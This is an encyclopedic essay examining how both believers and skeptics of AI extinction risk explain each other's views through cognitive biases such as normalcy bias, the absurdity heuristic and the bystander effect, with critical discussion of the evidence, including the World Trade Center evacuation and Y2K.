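# Cognitive-Bias Explanations of Belief and Disbelief in AI Risk

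## The dispute and the psychology it borrows

A bias explanation of a belief claims that someone holds it because of a systematic error in judgment and not because of the evidence. Both sides use such explanations in the argument over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. People who fear that outcome often say that their opponents cannot take a disaster seriously when nothing like it has happened before. People who dismiss the fear often attribute it to films, or to a tendency to be swayed by detailed stories and enormous numbers. Both sides borrow from experimental psychology that was developed in the 1970s to study human judgment, not AI.

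### The two camps

Concerned writers hold that advanced AI carries a serious risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many AI experts and public figures have signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...".

Skeptics hold that the risk is negligible, badly founded or greatly overstated. One of them is Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award in computer science and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The headline of Forlini (2026) summarizes his position: *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no superpowered system can suddenly appear and rule over people, as 박 (2026)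 reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

Views vary within both camps. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but he complains of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, at the urgent end of the other camp, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

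"Fantasies" describes a state of mind, as does "deluded", which LeCun applies in the rest of that headline to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Bias explanations also describe states of mind, but in scientific terms, and anyone who uses those terms takes on the obligations that come with them.

### Shortcut, standard, departure

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman set out the main ideas in *Judgment under uncertainty* (1974). They argued that people seldom calculate probabilities and instead use heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually give a good enough answer quickly. They illustrated this with how people judge distance by eye. The more sharply people see an object, the closer they judge it to be. This works because distant things generally look less sharp, but people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. A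 cognitive bias is an error of this sort, one that runs in a predictable direction when judged against a stated standard of correctness, here the measured distance.

For probability the standard is often a rule of arithmetic. In one of their experiments, subjects read short personality sketches that supposedly came from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some subjects learned that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to combine such a starting proportion with a piece of evidence:

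odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. Since both sets of subjects read the same sketches, the likelihood ratio cancels when one compares them, and the odds that a sketch describes an engineer should be about 5.44 times as high in the engineer-heavy condition as in the other, which is (70/30) ÷ (30/70). The subjects gave essentially the same answers in both. Even when a sketch contained no useful information, describing only a well-liked married man of 30 called Dick, they put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whether the true proportion of engineers was 70% or 30%. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging by resemblance to a stereotype and ignoring how common each profession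 was.

One can see the mistake about Dick without knowing his profession. This matters for AI because there is no record of earlier extinctions by machine against which to check a forecast of extinction. A charge of bias therefore has to rest on a rule that the forecast breaks, or on a comparison with other cases that the accused may well reject. Showing that someone used a heuristic is not enough, since Tversky and Kahneman thought heuristics "quite useful" in general, and a heuristic can produce a sound judgment.

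### Three questions, and where each error would fall

The camps argue over how probable a catastrophe is, how much it would destroy, and what it makes sense to do. Expected value ties these questions together. To find it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. A small example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a book chapter of 2008: a financial instrument earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. Its expected value is

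0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = $9.80 − $20.00 = −$10.20

so a buyer should expect to lose about ten dollars each time, although, as Yudkowsky remarks, it looks like a steady winner. Someone who has bought it twenty times still has a two-in-three chance of never having seen a loss. If that clean record persuades the buyer that the chance of a loss is half a percent, the expected value turns positive, at $4.95. The same happens if the buyer gets the probability right but weighs the loss of $1,000 as though it were $100. A buyer might also accept every figure and doubt the method, asking whether a sensible person always acts on the product of a probability and a value. With a 2% chance that doubt looks eccentric. It looks much less so when the probability is one in a trillion and the stake is the whole future of humanity.

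The errors that the camps allege against each other fall at different points in this sum.

| Question | Alleged error | What it consists of | Who usually alleges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How probable is it? | Normalcy bias | Treating signs of an unprecedented disaster as part of ordinary life | Concerned writers |
| How probable is it? | Absurdity heuristic | Judging a claim improbable because it is unlike anything familiar | Concerned writers |
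| How probable is it? | Availability heuristic | Judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind | Skeptics, who point to science fiction; concerned writers, who point out that nobody remembers an extinction |
| How probable is it? | Conjunction fallacy | Judging a detailed combination of events more probable than one of its parts | Skeptics |
| How much would be lost? | Scope insensitivity | Valuing the prevention of a harm nearly the same however many are harmed | Concerned writers |
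| What should be done? | Giving in to Pascal's mugging | Letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff compel an unreasonable action | Skeptics |

Most of the list concerns probability, and most of the disagreement seems to as well. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; revised September 2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into chains of premises. It then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for the points where the reasoning first diverged. Claims about causes made up 40.1% of those points, forecasts 25.7% and value judgments 11.1%. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks people cannot indefinitely control superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), both treat extinction as unacceptable. They differ over whether capabilities will arrive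 slowly enough for safety work to keep pace, and over whether anyone could recover from a failure.

These are the stated arguments of guests on a single podcast, and two people can agree that extinction is unacceptable and still disagree about how much effort a small chance of it deserves. But the result makes it unlikely that the dispute is mainly between people who value human survival and people who don't. If a bias explains much of the disagreement among speakers like these, it probably affects their estimates of p(doom), the field's term for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

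### What a bias explanation has to show

Koçak and colleagues deliberately leave aside why the speakers argue as they do. A bias explanation tries to answer that question, and it makes three claims. The first is that the bias exists, meaning that people make this error, in this direction, when judged against an agreed standard. The second is that the bias affects the people under discussion when they think about AI, not only students answering experimental questions about engineers. The third is that the bias produces their view, so they would think something else without it.

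Laboratory work can establish that a bias exists, but finding out whether it affects AI researchers or their critics requires studying how those people think about AI risk. Showing that the bias produces their view is harder still, because a person can have both a bias and a good argument. A programmer who grew up on films about killer robots may find the images easy to recall, but may also have spent ten years on the technical case and base the conclusion on that. To show that the films are responsible, one would have to find that the conclusion changes when their influence is removed. Even then the conclusion might be true, since people sometimes reach correct beliefs for bad reasons.

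Yudkowsky's chapter contains a rare case that touches all three parts. It involves the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by a general good or bad feeling about it instead of separately. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which Finucane and colleagues gave people information about the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Information that raised the perceived risk also lowered the perceived benefit, although it had no logical bearing on benefits, and the effect was much stronger under time pressure. The experiment shows that the bias exists. As evidence that it affects judgments about AI, Yudkowsky recalls once expecting larger benefits from AI than from any other technology and feeling "not the least anxiety" about it. After much closer study he expected about the same benefits but had become worried, which suggests that his good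 feeling about AI had lowered his estimate of the danger. But this is one person's memory of changing his mind, and a skeptic who started out frightened and became calmer after some reading could offer a similar memory as evidence that fear had raised the estimate.

### How the exchange began

The chapter is also the starting point of the exchange. Its draft, Yudkowsky (2006), *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, is dated 31 August 2006, when Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto. The final version appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. AI was only one of the dangers Yudkowsky had in mind, along with engineered viruses, nanotechnological war and physics disasters. He wrote the chapter to persuade people who assess such dangers that they needed to know the experimental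 research on human error, whatever their technical field.

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky why, if a risk of extinction was real, more people were not acting on it. He listed several possible reasons. People have no past extinction to recall. They prefer to give money where success is likely, and neglect the size of the stakes. They have seen too many films in which someone saves the world. They look around for signs of alarm, see that everyone else looks calm, and stay calm themselves.

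Nearly everything on that list leads people to worry too little, and concerned writers have mostly used it to make that point since. The rest of the chapter was less one-sided. Yudkowsky pointed out that every added detail makes a forecast less probable, and gave one of his own as an example. He had once predicted a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, which by then seemed to him "complete gibberish". He also complained about journalists who cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. Skeptics later made both points against concerned writers.

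The chapter lacked evidence about the people it was meant to explain. Yudkowsky acknowledged that "there is not yet experimental literature specific to the psychology of existential risks". The experiments in the chapter concern bank tellers, birds, floods and student theses, and they bear on whether the biases exist. Using those biases to explain anyone's opinion of AI was conjecture. Yudkowsky repeatedly warned readers, including in a separate section near the end, not to look for biases only in their opponents.

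Skeptics had their own explanations by the 2010s, many of which are collected in Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). In 2009, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had already described itself as "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", grouping forecasters with novelists. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objected that every doomsday scenario involves "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which might fail. Others wrote of "technopanic", "AI anxiety", "Terminator-like fantasies" and a "Frankenstein complex". Shermer's objection is better than a label like "technopanic" because anyone can test it by listing the contingencies and estimating the likelihood of each. "Technopanic" can't be tested because it doesn't specify a mental shortcut or a standard for judging error.

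Yampolskiy says that some skeptics of AI risk are experts in the wrong field or have not read the literature, and that others have salaries and stock options that depend on unobstructed AI development. Yampolskiy then lists cognitive biases: optimism bias (thinking oneself less exposed to harm than others are), confirmation bias (reading evidence as support for what one already thinks), and motivated reasoning by people whose self-worth a superior machine would threaten. Yampolskiy cites no measurement of any of these biases in AI researchers, and a financial interest is not a cognitive bias. Skeptics could also object to an argument in the same survey that closely resembles the reasoning they call Pascal's mugging. Against those who give superintelligence only a tiny chance of ever existing, Yampolskiy replies that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe",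 seems to count against them.

A later, longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), distinguishes denialists, who dismiss the dangers altogether, from skeptics, who grant some potential for harm but doubt its extent. It sorts the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". This classification treats each objection as a mistake before the reader has seen the reply, and some of the replies are weak. For instance, the survey responds to the argument that superintelligence is far off by saying that safety work may take even longer. That is a reason to start early, but it isn't evidence that the skeptic's timetable is an illusion.

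A later paper, *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), found that skepticism about this risk had received little rigorous academic treatment. It reconstructed three common arguments for skepticism: the Argument from Human Frailty, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, and the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from pressing present problems. None of the three depends on finding a psychological flaw in writers who are concerned about AI risk.

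## Normalcy bias and catastrophes nobody remembers

Disaster researchers use the term normalcy bias for slow reactions to a danger already under way, as when office workers smell smoke, assume it is something ordinary and keep typing. They also use it for failing to prepare for something that has never happened. When writers concerned about AI risk apply the term to AI, they mostly mean the failure to prepare, but many of their examples are slow reactions to fires and crashes.

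### How well researchers have established it

People often stay put when officials tell them to leave. After a landslide killed 75 people in Hiroshima Prefecture in 2014, the authorities put great effort into disaster education. According to *Can nudges save lives?*, the share of residents who had looked into shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018. Yet when heavy rain came in 2018, only 0.74% of people evacuated. Miyamura and Tanaka (2016), in *Analysis of Change of Disaster Prevention Awareness in Hidaka City, Hokkaido*, blamed normalcy bias for residents' weak awareness of danger. Toyama and Nagamine (2022), in *Is There a Normality Bias in the Spread of COVID-19?*, found signs of the bias among 710 adults in Tokyo.

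A low evacuation rate doesn't prove bias, since some people who stayed home may have lived on safe ground. The fair standard is what a sensible person would have done with the information available at the time, but researchers who know how the disaster ended may find it hard to apply. Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, argues that the bias is not strong when people face an alert, and that it develops afterwards, as they try to make sense of the event.

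An experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, which Yudkowsky describes, shows how much hindsight can distort such judgments. They asked people whether a city should have foreseen flood damage from a blocked drawbridge. Of those told only what the city knew at the time, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those also told that a flood had followed, 57% thought it so likely that the city had been negligent. Warning a third group about hindsight made no difference.

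Other disaster researchers stress how well people cope. *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003) sums up more than five decades of research by calling human responses to disasters "overwhelmingly adaptive and positive". It disputes the myth that crowds panic, so it doesn't rule out delay. Delay can also be sensible. In Ripley (2005), *How to Get Out Alive*, the disaster researcher Michael Lindell points out that most people never experience a disaster, and calls initial disbelief "the most reasonable reaction". Ripley also cites a finding by the sociologist Thomas Drabek that most people check with four or more sources before deciding whether to obey an evacuation order. This checking, which researchers call milling, takes time, but it is also how people find out whether a warning is real.

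Popular accounts give a single percentage for how many people show symptoms of normalcy bias during disasters. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, puts it at "about 80%". An article quoted elsewhere on that page, io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, puts it at about 70%. The lower figure looks like the remainder from Ripley's breakdown, in which 10% to 15% of people in disasters stay calm and act well, another 15% or fewer become hysterical, and the rest do very little because they are "stunned and bewildered". Io9 lists Ripley's magazine, *Time*, among its sources. If the 70% comes from there, it covers people who were too shocked to act, which is different from believing that nothing unusual is happening.

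### The evacuation of the World Trade Center

The most popular example comes from the attacks of 11 September 2001. In PauseAI's version, survivors waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers, some waited half an hour, and around 1,000 shut down their computers and finished other office tasks to carry on as normal.

*Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005), part of the official investigation, supports these numbers. It drew on telephone interviews with 803 randomly chosen survivors. In the north tower, which the first plane hit, the average delay was about six minutes, and a few people took more than 30. In the two towers, 6% and 7% of survivors had shut down computers, which suggests that roughly 1,000 of the 15,000 or so people who got out did so.

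The average is misleading because a few long delays pull it up. Half of the north tower's survivors had left their floor within three to five minutes, depending on how high up they were, and the most common answer was one minute or less. Only 3% said they had kept working, while 70% had talked to others, 46% had gathered belongings and 30% had helped someone. Many were trying to find out what had happened. The crash had disabled the public address system, so they never heard the order to evacuate, and 43% of those who looked for information could not find what they wanted. Scientific American's *9/11 survivors describe escapes in bid for safer skyscraper construction* reports a British study of 271 survivors, which concluded that more than half had delayed to gather information.

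The south tower is a better test because people there had 16 minutes between the two crashes to decide whether to leave. Around 9:00 an announcement told them to return to their offices, yet 86% to 91% of the survivors had started to leave before the second plane struck at 9:02:59. Interviews with survivors leave out anyone who died because they delayed, but the resulting bias can be bounded. Averill and colleagues estimate that 8,540 people were in the tower and 630 died. Even if none of those who died had started to leave, about four in five of all occupants had.

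The World Trade Center evacuation is poor evidence that most people ignore a disaster in front of them. Gershon, Magda and colleagues (2012) call it "largely successful" in *The World Trade Center evacuation study*. Some of the interviews do fit the popular story. One survivor, on a floor in the 60s of the north tower, went back to the fax machine after the crash to resend documents, feeling safe because of documentaries about the building. At first, only 41% of survivors in that tower thought their own lives were in danger.

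### Three other reasons for staying put

Several biases can keep a person at home during a flood warning. Someone with normalcy bias expects the usual high water. Someone with optimism bias believes in the flood but expects it to ruin other people's houses. Someone with status quo bias prefers to leave things as they are, so they might accept that their house will flood and still not move. Under the bystander effect, people are less likely to respond to an emergency when others are present, so a resident might wait because no neighbour has left. These biases have different remedies. Better evidence of the flood might move the resident with normalcy bias, while the one affected by the bystander effect may only need to see a neighbour packing a car.

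The bystander effect has the best experimental support for use against people who shrug off an unfamiliar danger. In a study published in 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. When a student sat with two confederates, people whom the experimenters had told to ignore the smoke, the figure fell to 10%. If members of a group had behaved as they did alone, the chance that at least one of three would report the smoke would have been

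1 − (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25) ≈ 98%

The students faced an ambiguous sign, and each took the others' calm as evidence that it was harmless. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky explained inaction on extinction risks partly in this way. The comparison was closer then, because many prominent researchers have since signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. A newcomer now finds some experts alarmed and others, like LeCun, unconcerned, which is more like the south tower's contradictory instructions than a room full of people ignoring smoke. People also take cues from others' alarm, so a young researcher whose colleagues all expect catastrophe may become frightened too.

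### From floods to extinction

The case for expecting people to underrate extinction has a simple form:

1. Nobody remembers a human extinction.
2. People judge how bad a disaster can be by the disasters they remember.
3. So people underrate the risk of extinction.

The main evidence for the second premise comes from flood plains. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates wrote that people who lived and worked there were "very much prisoners of their experience". Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth guarding against. Yudkowsky quotes this and adds a 1978 finding by Burton and colleagues that dams and levees make floods rarer, which leads people to feel safe and take fewer precautions. Large floods then do far more damage when they come, and average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky cautiously infers that extinction risks "may tend to be underestimated", since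 humanity has never experienced an extinction event.

Later interviews support Kates. In *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*, residents said they had never seen such a flood and had thought they could save themselves by going up to the roof. Managers had never seen one either and found extensive damage hard to imagine, and some departments did not evacuate. False warnings in the past had also added to the residents' disbelief, so although memory misled them about the size of the flood, their distrust of the warnings had some basis.

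Even if the premise holds for floods, it may not hold for extinction. Floods come in many sizes, so a small one is evidence that larger ones occur, and engineers can check residents' expectations against river records. AI has no agreed series of smaller disasters from which to extrapolate to extinction. People also form beliefs about the end of the world from sources other than memory, including religion and fiction. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, a skeptic about AI risk, cites polls in which 15% of people worldwide, and between a quarter and a third of Americans, expected the world to end in their lifetimes. Pinker uses the polls to show that gloomy predictions do harm, but they also count against the idea that people cannot imagine an end they don't remember.

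The conclusion also requires an estimate of the actual risk, which the premises leave out. If the chance of extinction by AI is one in a billion, a person who has never thought about it is hardly underrating it.

### What a survivor's record can show

The first premise is true of any population able to discuss it. Extinction leaves nobody to record it, so people could not find a past human extinction in their own history, however dangerous that history had been. This is an observer selection effect, a distortion that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. The interviews with World Trade Center survivors had a milder form of the same problem, because the people who died could not be interviewed.

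Suppose that 1,000 civilizations each face a 90% chance of extinction and another 1,000 each face a 1% chance. About 100 of the endangered civilizations survive, and about 990 of the safer ones. Historians in all 1,090 surviving civilizations find no extinction in their records. For a historian who takes survival as given, the clean record is equally probable in either kind of civilization, so it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

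This is a reason not to be reassured, though people sometimes mistake it for a reason to be afraid. In the example, a surviving historian who knew how many civilizations there were of each kind should bet on living in a safer one, at odds of 990 to 100. Philosophers disagree over whether survival is evidence in the same way when there is only one civilization and nobody knows how much danger it faced. Those who think it is conclude that a long past favours a low risk, while the others keep their earlier estimate. Neither group can infer a high probability of extinction from the fact that no extinction has occurred.

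Evidence of past dangers exists outside human memory. Geologists can date impacts and eruptions, and biologists can study the extinction of other species. Yudkowsky mentions the eruption of Toba, around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive and happened before writing existed to record it. This evidence concerns natural hazards that people have always lived with. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so humanity's long survival is weak evidence about its risks.

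### Doomsdays that failed

Skeptics reply that expecting ordinary life to continue is sound induction. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and PauseAI concedes that "every single one of them has been wrong so far". A listener who assumes the next such prediction will also fail is relying on a track record, which is normally good practice.

A standard rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes at 1/(*n* + 2). By that rule, after a hundred failed doomsday predictions, the next has a 1 in 102 chance of coming true, or about 1%. That is far below what most concerned writers believe, but it isn't negligible. The rule also treats every prediction as equally well founded, so a prophet's vision counts as much as a computer scientist's argument.

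Observer selection weakens the record further, since nobody could have added a correct prediction of extinction to the list. It does not affect predictions of smaller disasters, which people would have survived and remembered. Pinker cites several of these that failed. Followers of Thomas Malthus expected population growth to end in mass starvation, but the world has become better at feeding itself. Others repeatedly predicted that vital resources would run out, but markets and technology proved them wrong. These failures are evidence that experts and intellectuals exaggerate large dangers.

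It also matters which past warnings AI is compared to. PauseAI prefers the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 because he expected its seals to fail. His managers overruled him and the shuttle exploded. The two camps disagree largely about whether warnings about AI belong with Boisjoly's or with the Malthusians'. Picking out Boisjoly's warning also takes hindsight, since, as Yudkowsky notes, preventing the disaster would have meant attending to every warning that looked as serious as the one about the seals.

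Pinker's favourite comparison is the Y2K bug. He calls the possibility that AI will annihilate humanity a 21st-century version of it. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, and many of their programs were still running in the 1990s. Computer scientists warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read the year as 1900 and fail. Predictions ranged from lost bank balances to falling planes and launched missiles, and organizations around the world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker was in New Zealand, the first country to reach the new year, and nothing happened.

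Repaired computers were about equally likely to get through Y2K without trouble whether the danger was imaginary or programmers had removed it, so their success cannot show which was true. Pinker sees this, and compares the repairers to a salesman of elephant repellent who points out that there are no elephants. His evidence is that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either. This is the right kind of comparison, but defenders of the repairs answer that unprepared places relied less on old mainframes and often ran software that suppliers elsewhere had already corrected. Testing that answer would require similar systems, some repaired and some not, and Pinker does not offer any. His comparison does make the wildest forecasts look foolish, but it leaves open whether the banks, for instance, wasted their money.

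Y2K counts against the idea that people can't act on a danger without precedent. Governments and companies spent $100 billion to prevent a failure that no one had ever seen. Unlike warnings about AI, though, the Y2K warnings came with a fixed date and a fault that programmers could find in the code.

### The charge in use

After the story of the towers, PauseAI says of normalcy bias, "This is currently happening with AI," but it cites no study of how people respond to warnings about AI. It also advises readers to be patient with doubters, who "probably haven't been shown the same information". If so, lack of information is enough to explain their doubt, without a bias.

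Some concerned writers use a similar explanation for people who accept the danger. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), discusses why the heads of AI companies keep building systems they say could kill everyone. Amodei, for example, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at between 10% and 25%. Part of the supplement's answer, offered as a guess, is that these executives never truly imagined the end of the world because it "had never happened to anyone they knew". On this account, the bias keeps them from feeling and acting on the risk even though the probability they state is high. An executive with no such failure of imagination might also carry on because they believe a rival would build the same system anyway.

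Critics have also accused Pinker of normalcy bias. In his book *Enlightenment Now*, the source of the essay on Y2K, he argued that biological weapons have played little part in modern warfare since an international ban in 1972. One response attributed this argument to the bias, because the limited use of such weapons so far cannot show that engineered germs will never threaten humanity's existence. This is a fair criticism of the inference, but it is less convincing as a diagnosis of Pinker, because he takes some unprecedented catastrophes seriously. He describes nuclear war and climate change as real threats that are "nowhere near being solved", and he says that no one can promise a cataclysm will never happen.

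Concerned writers could answer that people have seen atomic bombs dropped and glaciers melt, so those dangers are easier to picture. But Pinker also gives reasons for treating AI differently. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire for dominance, and that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would test it before giving it control of the world. Concerned writers have replies to both claims, and both may be wrong, but neither depends on whether an AI catastrophe has happened before.

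## The absurdity heuristic and the dismissal of strange forecasts

Some people reject the idea of an AI catastrophe because it sounds silly, before they have thought about any past disaster. In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote about this habit as the absurdity heuristic, which is judging a claim improbable because it is unlike anything familiar. It overlaps with normalcy bias, but one can occur without the other. A flood twice as high as any on record would be unprecedented, but a hydrologist's prediction of one wouldn't sound absurd. A machine that outwits humanity and kills everyone would also be unprecedented, and the idea sounds absurd as well, like the plot of a film.

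### A mirror image of judging by resemblance

Yudkowsky based the absurdity heuristic on Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people judge by resemblance. He supposed that people also reason in the opposite direction, so the less something resembles the usual product of a process, the less likely they think it is that the process produced it. His examples of things that strike people as absurd were an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking. The heuristic is useful because people are right to disbelieve the first three.

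Yudkowsky described three circumstances in which the absurdity heuristic becomes a bias, and the blogger Scott Alexander later quoted them at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. In one, a person knows a law that contradicts the heuristic. Things don't usually fall upward, but anyone who can calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation. His historical example was the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whose accusers charged him with fraud in 1913 for telling investors that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic, and called his statements absurd.

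The heuristic also misleads people when they ignore good abstract evidence. Yudkowsky gave the example of studies that found no net benefit from extra medical spending. People reject these studies because everyone knows that medicine cures, though a reader who doubts them because of their methods isn't making this mistake. Finally, the heuristic fails when things stop looking familiar before the forecast period ends. Yudkowsky thought this was true of the future in general, because the look of everyday life changes so much in fifty years.

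The appeal to known laws helps writers concerned about AI only a little. De Forest's supporters could point to the physics of radio. Superintelligence breaks no law that anyone has identified, but there is no comparable theory for calculating when it will arrive or what it will do. The point that surface appearances change helps these writers more, though it only removes the objection that their forecasts sound strange. If how a forecast sounds is a poor guide to life in fifty years, sounding sensible doesn't support a forecast of quiet prosperity either.

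Yudkowsky still thought some strange forecasts could be ruled out. He wrote that none of the twentieth century's surprises had violated the conservation of energy, which physicists knew about in 1850. One of his readers pointed out that nuclear reactions do violate the law as physicists understood it then, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy.

All this is a hypothesis from an essay. Yudkowsky cited no experiment that isolates an absurdity heuristic, and wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" separate mental machinery for detecting absurdity. The nearest support comes from the experiments on resemblance, which concern engineers and lawyers, not future technology. Yudkowsky also suspected that people object more strongly to an absurd claim when someone's plan depends on it, which would be easy to test. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street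 seems odd, but a man who says a little blue man will catch him when he jumps off a cliff provokes a much stronger reaction. An experimenter could give two groups the same strange forecast about AI and ask only one of them to pay for precautions. If Yudkowsky was right, that group should find the forecast less believable.

### Keeping score

Yudkowsky also claimed that over the last few centuries, dismissing outcomes as "absurd" had done worse than maximum entropy, which means spreading belief evenly over the possibilities and so giving 50% on every yes-or-no question. He wrote that people would have done better to say "I don't know".

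A scoring rule makes the claim precise. The logarithmic score gives a forecaster a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred, measured in nats. The penalty is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and large for one who was confident and wrong. Suppose 10% of the claims people call absurd come true.

| Probability given to each "absurd" claim | Cost if it comes true | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost |
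|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 2.303 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 1% | 4.605 | 0.010 | 0.470 |
| One in a million | 13.816 | 0.000001 | 1.382 |

The best probability to give an absurd-sounding claim is 10%, the true rate. Someone who says 1% is overconfident but still does better than someone who says 50%, unless more than about 15% of such claims come true. Someone who takes "absurd" to mean one in a million does much worse, and falls behind the person who says 50% once about 5% of them come true.

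Yudkowsky's claim depends on how often absurd-sounding claims come true, and we can't learn that from the famous cases. His readers objected that things which looked absurd a century ago and then happened are a highly selected sample. One quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. A fair test would need a list, compiled in 1900, of everything people then considered absurd, including all the perpetual-motion machines. Another reader remembered a list of forecasts from 1900, perhaps half of which had come true or nearly so. But those forecasters presumably believed their forecasts, so their success is little evidence of how often claims that everyone laughed at come true.

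The same discussion produced a distinction between two meanings of "absurd". A person can mean that a claim's strangeness is some evidence against it, or that its probability is close to zero. The table supports the first, milder use. It is reasonable to think a forecast less likely because it sounds outlandish, but lowering its probability to one in a million requires a further reason. This objection applies to a skeptic who gives AI catastrophe a negligible probability because it sounds ridiculous, but not to one who reaches the same figure by argument.

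### Where an argument may stop

Alexander wrote his essay after a reader caught him using the heuristic. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi project that included plans for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and, by his comparison, as long as Ireland. His main argument was that this was absurd. The reader asked how he could say so when he believed in things that others find absurd, including AI risk.

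His defence is that every argument eventually relies on an appeal to absurdity. Suppose he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. He would have to assume that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check that against their other construction projects, but then he would be assuming that they had no secret technology, and so on. At some point he has to dismiss the remaining possibility as too silly to investigate.

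Alexander thinks that in conversation, a writer can stop at the first point the audience accepts. Mockery was enough for Neom because almost nobody believed in it, but it isn't enough when people disagree. When he was young, he read a book claiming scientific proof of extrasensory perception and looked for rebuttals. He found only people laughing at the idea, so he learned nothing about the studies. By this standard, calling AI catastrophe absurd isn't enough when the audience includes writers who are concerned about it, because the audience disagrees about whether it is absurd.

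A person thinking alone has no audience to tell them when to stop. Astral Codex Ten offers "parts of a mediocre answer" to this problem. People can keep a record of their predictions. If events they call 1% likely happen a third of the time, they are stopping too early, and by the arithmetic above they would do better tossing a coin. They can also reopen a question when someone they trust brings them facts, and occasionally investigate something they feel sure about.

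Alexander's remaining suggestion, to ask why a claim came to one's attention, matters most for bias explanations. Nobody needs a reason to doubt that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because nobody has a reason to believe it. But a government had staked $500 billion on Neom, so to dismiss the project he has to explain why it would waste so much money. He attributes this to a megalomaniac ruler surrounded by people afraid to disagree. He says he hates Bulverism, the trick of explaining why opponents are wrong before showing that they are, but admits that his explanation is much the same.

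Skeptics of AI risk are in the same position. If they consider extinction by AI absurd, they have to explain why prominent AI researchers signed a statement about it, and they can point to science fiction or groupthink. This explanation makes disbelief easier, because the signatures no longer have to mean that the danger is real. But the skeptics adopted it to protect a judgment they had already made, so it adds nothing to the case against the signatories unless there is separate evidence for it.

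### Newport's fairy tale

The computer scientist Cal Newport published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport doesn't expect superintelligence, but he condemns OpenAI for reckless experiments with hacking agents and expects more "cyber mayhem" if AI companies carry on as they are.

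Much of Newport's wording appeals to strangeness. Besides the fairy tale in the title, it includes "sci-fi scenarios", a "digital God" and an "AI messiah". Newport also calls the Anthropic employees "far too weird" to be expected to act reasonably. That might justify regulating Anthropic, but it isn't a reason to think the company's machines won't work.

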